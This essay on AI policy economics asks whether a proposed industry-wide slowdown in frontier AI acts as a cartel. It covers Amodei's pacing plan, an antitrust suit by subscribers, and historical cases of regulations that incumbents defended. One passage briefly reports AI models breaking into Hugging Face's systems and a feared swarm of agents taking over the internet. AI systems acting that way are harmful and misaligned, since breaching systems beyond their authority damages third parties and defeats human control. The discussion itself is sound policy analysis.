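Large AI companies could profit from a rule that slows everyone down, themselves included, as well as from one that raises their rivals' costs. Each company spends heavily to improve its models faster than its competitors, and much of that spending cancels out, because companies that improve equally fast win no customers from each other. They would all save money if they all slowed down. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks like a cartel, which American antitrust law forbids.

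### Why a slowdown needs enforcement

Suppose two equal companies, A and B, each sell $20 billion of AI services a year. Research costs a company $15 billion a year if it races and $10 billion if it slows down. If only one slows down, it loses $8 billion of its sales to the other. Ignoring all other costs, their yearly profits in billions of dollars are:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
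| A slows down | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 13 |
| A races | A earns 13, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn $5 billion, although each could have earned $10 billion if neither had raced. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to have seen their own position similarly. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes a July 2026 statement, quoted in a lawsuit, in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

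The companies might keep a voluntary agreement if they could catch each other cheating. A company caught after a year would have gained $3 billion once, but would then earn $5 billion less every year for as long as the race went on. But a company can train a model in secret, so the agreement would need somebody inside each company to check for cheating.

A law could have the same effect by imposing penalties. In this example, any penalty above $3 billion a year would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. The maximum penalty in California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, would be too small to change that choice. The law would double both companies' profits while giving safety researchers more time. The Civil Aeronautics Board similarly limited competition among American airlines.

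Incumbents usually gain most from rules that require little of them. An enforced slowdown is an exception, because it saves the companies money only if it actually slows them down. Neither company would want it repealed, which could help it last, but each would like a loophole for itself.

However, the extra profit disappears once each company has lost $5 billion in sales, either to competitors outside the agreement or because customers won't pay as much for models that improve slowly. Lost sales may do a lot of harm to a company that has promised investors rapid growth.

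### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on September 12, 2026 for an industry-wide slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he did not want to halt training or technical progress.

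He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that he feared a worse version of the July accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. He thought a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

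Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thought current models were far more useful for this, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Before he asked for a slowdown, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called in July for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

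Amodei's plan has three steps, which the companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training processes.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
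- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Agreeing on a pace of development would be harder, because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei wanted the government to help mediate and to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

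The evaluators are the part of the plan that would make a slowdown stable. Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and in the example above they would catch the company that raced in secret. A cartel needs the same kind of monitoring, so asking for evaluators is not by itself evidence of either motive.

It is more worrying that the September plan has the companies coordinating on the limits themselves, though with government help. The companies would know the dangers better than anyone else, but they would also know best which limit would suit them. A government agency that set the pace after hearing from customers and smaller developers would be less open to the charge of running a cartel.

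### How the other companies responded

Elon Musk endorsed the proposal within about an hour, writing "Dario is right", according to the complaint that Levine summarises. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

These endorsements required little of the companies. The only specific commitment was Altman's promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic on outside evaluators, which Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. A company can admit evaluators and still develop its models as fast as before.

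Altman went further two days later, saying that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI on September 21. Critics suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to entrench themselves against smaller rivals. Technical standards would be a poor tool for a cartel, since they usually govern how companies build and test a product rather than how quickly they improve it. But standards that matched OpenAI's existing practice could raise its rivals' costs.

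David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted product liability, not government approval, to discipline the industry. If only one company slowed down in the example above, its profit would fall from $5 billion to $2 billion while its rival's rose to $13 billion. Liability could change that, but only if courts made racing more expensive than slowing down, and courts usually act after the harm has happened.

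### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind the chatbot Grok. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages.

These four plaintiffs complain that the price stayed the same while the product became worse than it would have been under competition, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. They argue that subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so slower improvement amounts to an overcharge. The slowdown in the example is profitable for the same reason, since both companies cut research spending by a third while customers keep paying each of them $20 billion.

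The plaintiffs rely on public statements, treating the essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts accept that argument, companies will have a reason not to ask the government for permission, even though asking is how they would get the government to supervise their talks.

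The case has obvious weaknesses. Publicly agreeing that an industry should slow down does not commit a company to a particular pace. The plaintiffs also concede, according to Levine, that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product on sale. They argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. The private talks that Lehane confirmed may matter more than the posts, depending on what the companies discussed.

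No court had ruled on any of this by early October. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is scheduled for December 23, 2026.

The plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition among them. So the companies could ask legislators for a slowdown they might not be allowed to arrange privately. That gives them another reason to prefer legislation, whether they care mainly about safety or profit.

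### Whether the companies need an antitrust exemption

Companies could use an exemption to exchange warnings or to agree on how fast to develop their models. Exchanging warnings threatens competition much less. If one developer discovers that criminals have found a way round its safeguards, it can tell the others without any of them selling less or improving their models more slowly.

A bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff, which Mills dates to July 2026, would create a narrow exemption of this kind for AI companies that share information about threats. An agreement on the pace of development would need a much broader one.

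In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman's refusal to wait supports their suspicion that the companies can talk without an exemption. An exemption might still be useful, however, because a company willing to discuss test methods might be afraid to discuss delaying a model without one.

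Regulators could instead publish guidance on which conversations they consider acceptable. But private customers could still sue, as the four subscribers did, so guidance would offer less protection than Amodei asked for.

### The objection to an industry policing itself

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the AI industry should not regulate itself, even if its leaders mean well. He believed Amodei was sincerely worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. In his view, every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, and the company would revise any part that got in its way. He thought governments should instead enforce regulations more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

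Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf objected that bank supervisors have the force of law and the threat of heavy fines behind them. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators, having seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicted that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff around them would eventually apply to work for the company, while those on similar salaries would depend on people with money invested in its success. He compared the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

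This is a serious objection to relying on evaluators for safety, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of forming a cartel. Evaluators too weak to stand up to Anthropic could not assure OpenAI that Anthropic was really slowing down, so the agreement would probably collapse. If Karpf is right about the evaluators, a voluntary plan is more likely to leave the race mostly unchanged than to create an effective cartel.

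Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answered the objection in November by including embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also wanted companies that followed the law to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. A cartel would not normally want this, because it would let fifty states add to its members' costs.

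### Whether competitors could catch up

A slowdown helps the leading companies only if others don't use it to overtake them, so much depends on whom it binds. Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on some scale of ability and a follower's scores 100. Both normally gain 10 points a month, which puts the follower six months behind. After a year, their scores would be:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
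|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 280 | 220 | 60 |
| Nobody may go above 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Only the leader must go at half speed | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| Both must go at half speed | 220 | 160 | 60 |

A limit on only the best models wipes out the lead within a year, so a market leader that cares only about profit would have little reason to seek one. Halving everyone's rate of progress keeps the gap at 60 points, but the follower needs twelve months instead of six to match the leader's current model, so the leader can sell something nobody else offers for twice as long.

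As worded, the September plan is closer to halving everyone's speed, at least for the largest companies. Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress at frontier companies across the democratic world. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give frontier developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI all slowed by the same proportion, their ranking would stay roughly the same.

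Because the plan addresses frontier companies, a smaller American developer could catch up at full speed until it reached the frontier.

Chinese developers are the most important followers, because no American law can directly limit how fast they improve. Amodei wants to preserve the lead over them by other means. In November he still favoured controls on exports to China alongside talks on safety, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports for restraining Chinese development. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic had similarly urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

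AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown might also slow Chinese companies without any agreement, because Chinese developers that train on the outputs of American models would have less capable models to learn from. This could protect part of the American lead, but it would not stop Chinese developers from improving by their own methods.

The text therefore supports a slowdown that mostly preserves the leaders' position, as a cartel would want. But a safety plan would need to do much the same. A model that can attack power grids is as dangerous in the third-placed company's hands as in the leader's, and a company that expected its rivals to overtake it would soon stop cooperating. Amodei also has a reason besides profit to want Anthropic to stay ahead, since he believes the leading company has more power to move the others towards safer practices.

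The speed limit on recursive self-improvement could hurt the leading company more than the other proposals would. If AI systems can speed up their own development, the company with the best system might pull further ahead every month, and a limit would take away that advantage. A company confident of winning that race would have little commercial reason to ask for a limit.

What the companies do with the money they save would be better evidence of their motives. In the first example, each saves $5 billion a year on research by slowing down. If they spend it all on making their models safe, each company's profit stays at $5 billion. If they keep it, their customers are paying for a product that arrives later and is safer only because of the delay.

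## Whether support from beneficiaries made other regulations last

The third step in the argument is that incumbents' support keeps a rule in force. AI has no long record to examine, because California passed the first American law on frontier models only in September 2025. But some companies in other industries spent decades defending rules that favoured them. Economists and political scientists have also tried to explain why a rule that benefits somebody might be hard to remove.

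### How later owners come to depend on a rule

Many government programmes seem designed to help a particular industry, yet the people in the industry do no better than anyone else. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, argued that only those in the industry when a programme starts gain from it. When they sell up, the price includes all the benefits that buyers expect from the programme, so the buyers earn just a normal return. But the buyers would lose heavily if the government ended the programme, so they fight to keep it.

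The usual example is the New York taxi medallion. Since 1937 the city has limited the number of yellow cabs by requiring each to have a medallion, a licence that its owner can sell or lease to a driver. The first owners paid about $10. According to a report by the FTC, the American competition regulator, a popular view among economists is that such systems give the first owners a windfall.

By 2013 a medallion cost $1.3 million, according to CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* Suppose that buyers wanted to earn 5 percent a year and expected the income from leasing a medallion to stay the same for ever. They would pay $1.3 million if that income was $65,000 a year:

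$65,000 ÷ 0.05 = $1,300,000

A buyer who paid $1.3 million in cash would earn $65,000 a year in lease income, the same as from any other investment returning 5 percent. If the city then let anybody drive a cab, that income would disappear and the buyer would lose the whole $1.3 million.

If the buyer instead put in $300,000 and borrowed $1 million at 5 percent, interest would take $50,000 of the yearly income and leave $15,000, which is again 5 percent of the buyer's own money. In March 2017, after the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft had arrived, one medallion sold for $241,000. A buyer who sold at that price would have lost the $300,000 and still owed $759,000. *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) put the price at $115,000 that October, 91 percent below the peak.

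At the record price, New York's 13,605 yellow-cab medallions would have been worth $17.7 billion together, so their owners had a lot to defend. The economist John Kay wrote in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004) that the city's cab trade "cannot now be deregulated", because doing so would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their cabs. He thought a gradual phase-out wouldn't help either, since nobody would want to buy an asset that was certain to lose value.

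Kay admired a Dublin plan to give new taxi licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers. But Ireland's High Court had already struck that plan down in 2000, and the government had then opened the trade to any qualified driver despite the owners' protests. So a government could end a restriction that its beneficiaries defended, at least after a court ruling.

Tullock's claim about normal returns also needs some qualification. The Manhattan Institute calculates that the price of a medallion rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, compared with 1,675 percent for the Dow Jones share index. People who bought in 1975 evidently earned much more than a normal return. The price of a privilege reflects only the benefits that buyers foresee, and these buyers had not foreseen how scarce cabs would become.

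Buyers also allowed for the risk of losing the privilege. The Cato Institute's *Should taxi medallion owners be compensated* describes a 1994 analysis that valued the income from leasing a medallion forever at $240,000, using a 5 percent interest rate, although medallions sold for only $100,000. That valuation implies an income of $12,000 a year, or 12 percent of the price. If fear of deregulation explains the whole gap, buyers priced medallions as though the income had about a 6 percent chance of vanishing each year, even though the city had not changed the system since the 1930s.

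Shareholders can sell the benefit of a regulation much as licence holders can, even though the American AI laws do not create a licence that a company can sell. If a law added $100 million a year to a developer's profits, investors who wanted a 5 percent annual return would pay up to $2 billion more for the company. Its founders could sell their shares and keep the gain, while later shareholders would lose that $2 billion if the legislature repealed the law. A law has this effect only if it makes the company more profitable, and most of the AI laws so far probably don't.

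### Investments that depend on a rule

People often say that policies last because those who benefit form a lobby to defend them. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995; final version 1999) argues that this explanation is incomplete. If farmers have enough political power to keep a subsidy, they should also have enough to obtain one, so the subsidy would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. A theory of persistence has to show that introducing a policy gives people a new reason to want it.

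In their model, that reason is an investment. A firm can operate in sector A or in sector B, which the government may decide to favour, and it has to pay each time it moves. The following numbers, in millions of dollars, satisfy the model's assumptions:

- the firm earns 10 in sector A;
- it earns 15 in sector B with the policy and 6 without it;
- moving costs 3;
- the policy costs the public 12.

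If the firm is still in sector A, the policy would raise its profit from 10 to 12, because it would pay 3 to move to sector B and earn 15 there. It would therefore spend up to 2 on lobbying for the policy. If the firm has already moved, it earns 15 with the policy. Without the policy, it would pay 3 to move back and earn 10, leaving it with 7, so it would spend up to 8 on lobbying to keep the policy. The difference between the two lobbying amounts is always twice the moving cost, because a firm that has moved has already paid to move once and would have to pay again to return.

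Keeping the policy also takes a smaller contribution than obtaining it. The politician in the model cares about both the country's total wealth and campaign contributions. While the firm is in sector A, the policy would make the country poorer by 10. Once the firm is in sector B, keeping the policy makes the country poorer by only 4, because repeal would mean paying for another move. If the politician accepts $1 in contributions for every $2 of harm, the firm would have to contribute 5 to obtain the policy, which is worth only 2 to it at that point. After the move, it would have to contribute only 2 to keep the policy, which is now worth 8. The firm will therefore pay to keep the policy even though it wouldn't have paid to obtain it.

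Coate and Morris assume that only the firm can lobby. If citizens could organise too, they would outbid the firm whenever a policy made the country poorer. Opponents of AI restrictions are organised and rich, since they include chipmakers, investors and companies that release open-weight models.

The model also assumes an investment that loses value when the policy ends, which is not true of every compliance cost. A developer that has spent $20 million on a safety team to comply with a law can't get that money back, but repeal would let it dismiss the team and save next year's $20 million. It would still prefer to keep the law if repeal would save its rivals even more and they would use the money to take its customers. But an auditing firm that has trained a hundred people to carry out legally required audits would lose most of its business if the law were repealed, so it has a simpler reason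 to defend the law than the developers it audits do.

### Why some reforms unravel

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik studied why some reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines lasted and others did not. The reforms were meant to benefit the general public, often against the wishes of powerful interest groups. AI restrictions are similar, because they make everybody a little safer and a few rich companies pay for them.

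Kelman reported in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that most of the reforms in Patashnik's book lost much of their force. Sometimes Congress left a reform on the books but added new policies that defeated its purpose, which Patashnik calls "smothering".

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was meant to remove tax breaks for particular groups. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, point out that it did not change Congress's procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could ask for the tax breaks again. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes as president. The reforms that lasted tended to destroy the institutions and alliances behind the old policy, which left its supporters without the means to restore it.

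A policy also needs supporters who benefit enough to defend it. In the 1960s the Model Cities programme was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same budget. No city received enough to care much about the programme, and within a few years the government folded it into another one.

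Even generous benefits don't guarantee support. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and to charge the richest of them up to an extra $800 a year. Opponents falsely claimed that everybody would pay the full $800. Poorer people, who had the most to gain, turned against the law too, and Congress repealed it about a year later.

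Patashnik and Zelizer think a policy that spreads its benefits thinly across the public usually lasts because it changes institutions or because it creates business for service providers, who then protect it. In AI, auditors and independent evaluators could become such a group. They are few and small now, but a law that required their services would give them money and a reason to lobby.

### Four regulations compared

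Four well-known regulations had support from companies that stood to gain:

| Regulation | Who gained | How long it lasted | What ended it or kept it | Whether it served its stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline regulation | Established airlines, which faced almost no new national competitors | 40 years, from 1938 to 1978 | Congress ended it although most airlines objected | Partly: service was stable, but fares were high |
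| New York taxi medallions | The first owners, and later ones who sold before the crash | Since 1937 | The limit survives, but ride-hailing companies work under different rules | Partly: it limited the number of cabs, but passengers struggled to find one |
| Montreal Protocol | Companies that sold substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, including DuPont | Since 1987, with stricter limits over time | New scientific evidence, investment in substitutes and limits on trade with outsiders | Yes: the ozone layer is recovering |
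| US tobacco law | Probably Philip Morris and other established cigarette brands | Since 2009 | Support from health groups, and fees from companies that fund the regulator | Partly: smoking has fallen, but it was already falling |

### Airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler used as an example of control over entry, decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Airline deregulation* describes the result as a national cartel. Support from beneficiaries was not enough to preserve these rules. Most of the industry strongly opposed deregulation, according to the Reason Foundation's *Re-regulating airlines won’t help air travelers*, and the Board had been on its side for most of four decades.

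The airlines gained less from regulation than it seemed. The board stopped them from competing on price, so they competed by serving better meals and flying more often, which left planes emptier. This used up much of the extra revenue. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, described a similar problem with a proposal to hand out Alaska's oil revenue in cash. Any American could have moved there to collect a share, and newcomers would have kept arriving until most of the advantage of living in Alaska was gone. Medallion owners did not have this problem, because nobody could compete for the income from a medallion without buying one.

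The board had no authority over flights within a single state, and airlines that flew only inside California or Texas charged much less than regulated airlines for similar distances. Their lower fares made it hard to argue that passengers needed the board's protection.

The politics changed as well. The board's own chairman from 1975 to 1977, John Robson, took up the issue, and according to the Hoover Institution, President Jimmy Carter and Senator Ted Kennedy led the drive for deregulation. Robson's successor, the economist Alfred Kahn, began to relax the rules before Congress acted. *What caused airline deregulation* quotes the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who concluded that by the end of the 1970s "capture was nowhere in sight". According to the article, the theory of capture indeed can't explain deregulation, but economists' ideas were probably not enough on their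 own.

Deregulation then lasted for the reasons Patashnik gives. The 1978 act abolished the board, so the airlines lost the agency that had argued for the old system. The companies that had benefited most from regulation went bankrupt, and new airlines that deregulation had made possible replaced them.

The rules that most airlines fought for disappeared, but the government still regulates aircraft safety, which became a separate agency's job in 1958. Airlines have a commercial interest in safety too, since frightened passengers don't fly, but that interest does not depend on keeping competitors out.

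### Taxis

New York never repealed the medallion system, but Uber's cars did not need medallions because the city treated them as "for-hire vehicles", a class with lighter rules. In February 2014 the city auctioned 168 medallions for about $805,000 to $965,000 each. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) describes a driver who bought one with a partner for $910,013 and expected it to pay for his retirement. By December, 58 bidders had backed out of purchases worth $47 million. Uber was expanding its fleet from 7,000 to 16,000 cars, and by March 2015 it had more cars in the city than there were yellow cabs.

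The owners sued in several cities, arguing that the government had taken their property or treated them unfairly, but they mostly lost. One appeals court said that the city was "not confiscating any taxi medallions" but "merely exposing the taxicab companies to new competition" (quoted by the legal blog Inverse Condemnation). In New York, an appeals court dismissed similar claims because it did not consider medallion cabs and for-hire vehicles alike enough to need the same rules (*Progressive Credit Union v. City of New York*, 2018, on Justia).

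Uber caused only part of the collapse. In 2011 the state had authorised 18,000 licences for a new class of green taxi, against the interests of medallion owners. Wyman thinks these taxis did much less damage than Uber because they worked in areas that yellow cabs rarely served. The law review note *Distressed Drivers* also includes fraud in the medallion market in its account of the debt crisis. If fraud had pushed the 2013 price above what the income from a medallion justified, the price would have fallen somewhat even without Uber.

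In 2018 New York stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, but tens of thousands of these cars were already on the road, and taxi medallion prices did not recover. The law limiting the number of taxis was still in force, but medallion owners had lost nearly all the money it was worth to them. An incumbent AI developer could face the same problem if a law covered only models built with more than a certain amount of computing power and competitors found a way to build equally good models with less.

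### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for the next decade, and it cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked less likely. But in September 1986 it called for an international limit. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

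Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. In the 1997 article *There's Money in the Air*, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe presented its support as a business strategy. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue and were not very profitable. DuPont was also better able than most rivals to develop substitutes it could sell at a higher price. An international limit, unlike an American law, would also bind its foreign competitors.

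The timing makes it unlikely that DuPont had planned all along to profit from a ban. According to Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), most of the progress on substitutes came after the protocol. In early March 1988, six months after governments signed it, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. About three weeks later, just after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, the company promised to stop making CFCs.

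DuPont may also have wanted to limit the damage to its business. An environmental group's lawsuit had already pushed the US government towards making its own rules, and the company could expect to be blamed, and perhaps sued, for skin cancers. By 1988, profit, fear of something worse and the scientific evidence all favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

The later history of the CFC phase-out fits Coate and Morris's theory better than any other case here. DuPont and its competitors spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing substitutes and building plants to make them. Those plants would have lost much of their value if customers had been free to go back to cheap CFCs. When two Republican congressmen proposed in 1995 to repeal or delay the American phase-out, companies that had already paid for the change had a strong financial reason to oppose them,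 and the proposals failed.

Restrictions on trading CFCs with countries that had not joined also protected the treaty, because a manufacturer couldn't easily escape it by moving abroad. So did funding for poorer countries to switch away from CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production completely, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. There was some cheating, including smuggling in the 1990s and illegal production in eastern China that scientists detected in the 2010s, but not enough to undermine the treaty.

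The companies did not support every new limit. Some of their first substitutes, HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. Manufacturers had invested in HCFCs and wanted to keep selling them for as long as possible. Companies that have invested because of a rule therefore have reason both to defend it and to resist a stricter one.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, had supported such a law for years. Many health groups also supported it, which makes this one of the closest modern examples of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's biggest brand.

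The law limited advertising, which a small brand needs more than Marlboro does. Cigarettes that were on sale by February 2007 could stay on the market, while newer products needed the FDA's permission. Philip Morris also had reasons to support regulation that had little to do with its rivals. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents for a 2005 article and found that it hoped regulation would improve its public image and make its business more predictable.

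The law is still in force, but it is hard to say how much Philip Morris has contributed to that. Fees from tobacco companies pay for the FDA's work on tobacco, so opponents in Congress can't simply cut its budget. The public reason for the law, that smoking kills people, is also as strong as ever. Reynolds and Lorillard challenged its marketing limits, and a federal appeals court upheld most of them in 2012 without help from Philip Morris.

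The law did not protect Philip Morris from competition by e-cigarette makers. The FDA did not regulate most e-cigarettes until 2016, and the start-up Juul soon dominated that market. In December 2018 Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, and it later wrote off almost the entire investment. Altria has since urged the FDA to act against e-cigarettes that companies sell without permission. The argument about incumbents predicts this behaviour, although Altria asked for stricter enforcement against newcomers rather than against itself.

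The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 11 percent in 2023. Smoking had been declining for decades, and taxes and e-cigarettes also contributed, so the law explains at most part of the drop. One of the strongest measures it made possible, a ban on menthol cigarettes, never took effect. The FDA proposed it in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

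### When support can protect a rule

These cases suggest that support from beneficiaries is most likely to protect a rule under four conditions.

The first condition is that the companies that benefit from a regulation keep benefiting. Taxi medallions often changed hands, but every buyer had the same reason to defend the limit. The airlines' interests diverged, and United, the largest, eventually supported deregulation because the Civil Aeronautics Board was stopping it from growing. AI developers' interests could diverge just as easily. A company with the best model may like a rule that makes challengers wait for approval, then dislike it a year later if it has fallen behind.

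Beneficiaries also need to own something that would lose value if the regulation were repealed, such as a taxi medallion or a factory that makes substitutes for CFCs. A frontier developer's most valuable assets are its models, staff and computing power, which would be worth about as much, and possibly more, without a safety law. A law that required expensive hardware, such as secure data centres or chips with built-in monitoring, would lead companies to make more investments that they would lose value on if it were repealed, giving them more reason to defend it.

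A third condition is that newcomers can't get round the rule. The ozone treaty came closest to meeting it, because it limited trade with countries that had not signed. Uber got round the medallion system within a few years, and the board had never regulated airlines that flew only within California or Texas. AI laws are vulnerable because a state or national law can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, and cheaper training methods may produce dangerous models that fall below the coverage threshold.

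Finally, the public reason for the rule has to keep persuading people. Congress created the airline board during the Depression to protect a young industry from ruinous competition, but that reason was no longer convincing in the 1970s. The case for the ozone treaty, by contrast, became stronger as scientists learned more. Patashnik and Zelizer warned that opponents of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms could argue during a boom that the financial crisis was long past. AI laws could face a similar argument, because if they prevent accidents, people may conclude that AI was never very dangerous.

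Only the ozone treaty clearly met all four conditions. It also forced DuPont to give up a whole line of business, so a company can help preserve a rule that really restrains it if it has other products to sell.

### How long laws usually last

Four cases can't show how often beneficiaries succeed in protecting a rule. Writers remember the medallion system and the ozone treaty for their dramatic histories, but are less likely to write about an obscure rule that a legislature dropped despite industry support. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said that people believe government programmes are immortal because they look at the ones that survived. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a similar criticism that academic research has tended to study policies that created their own supporters.

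Political scientists have better evidence on how long spending programmes last. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined all 2,059 programmes that the US federal government set up between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In its first ten years, a programme had about a 1 percent chance of ending each year, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially. At those rates, about 90 percent of programmes would still exist after ten years, but only 60 to 66 percent would have survived without major changes. The risk of ending started to fall after about a decade.

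Programmes were more likely to end when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, and many ended in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied laws in general and found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if more members had originally voted against it. Some of those amendments may have strengthened the laws. Both studies suggest that a law's survival depends partly on how many members voted for it and who wins the next few elections, whatever the regulated companies want.

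These figures may not apply to AI laws. Most spending programmes give money to people who would miss it, while a restriction mainly imposes costs, so restrictions may be easier to repeal. The studies also did not compare rules that incumbents supported with rules they opposed, which would test the argument directly.

If nine out of ten federal programmes survive their first decade, an AI law still in force in 2035 will not be good evidence that large developers protected it. Better evidence would be a serious attempt at repeal that failed because those developers fought it.

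## Attempts to delay, override or repeal AI rules

Since May 2025, politicians, companies and officials have made several serious attempts to block, suspend or weaken AI laws. Some of these attempts failed, but large developers contributed little to their failure, because most had either supported them or not got involved.

| Attack | Who pressed for it | Who resisted | Outcome by early December 2026 |
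|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Andreessen's firm, White House advisers | State officials of both parties, parents, advocacy groups, Anthropic's chief executive | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Preemption in the defence bill (late 2025) | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Andreessen's firm, the White House | State lawmakers, unions, faith leaders, members of the armed services committees | Congress left it out |
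| Executive order against state AI laws (December 2025) | President Trump | State legislators, privacy groups | No court has overturned a state AI law because of it |
| Lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act (April 2026) | xAI, the Justice Department | Few defenders with any power | Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law |
| Three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | The draft's sponsors, from both parties | House Democrats' AI commission, safety groups | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
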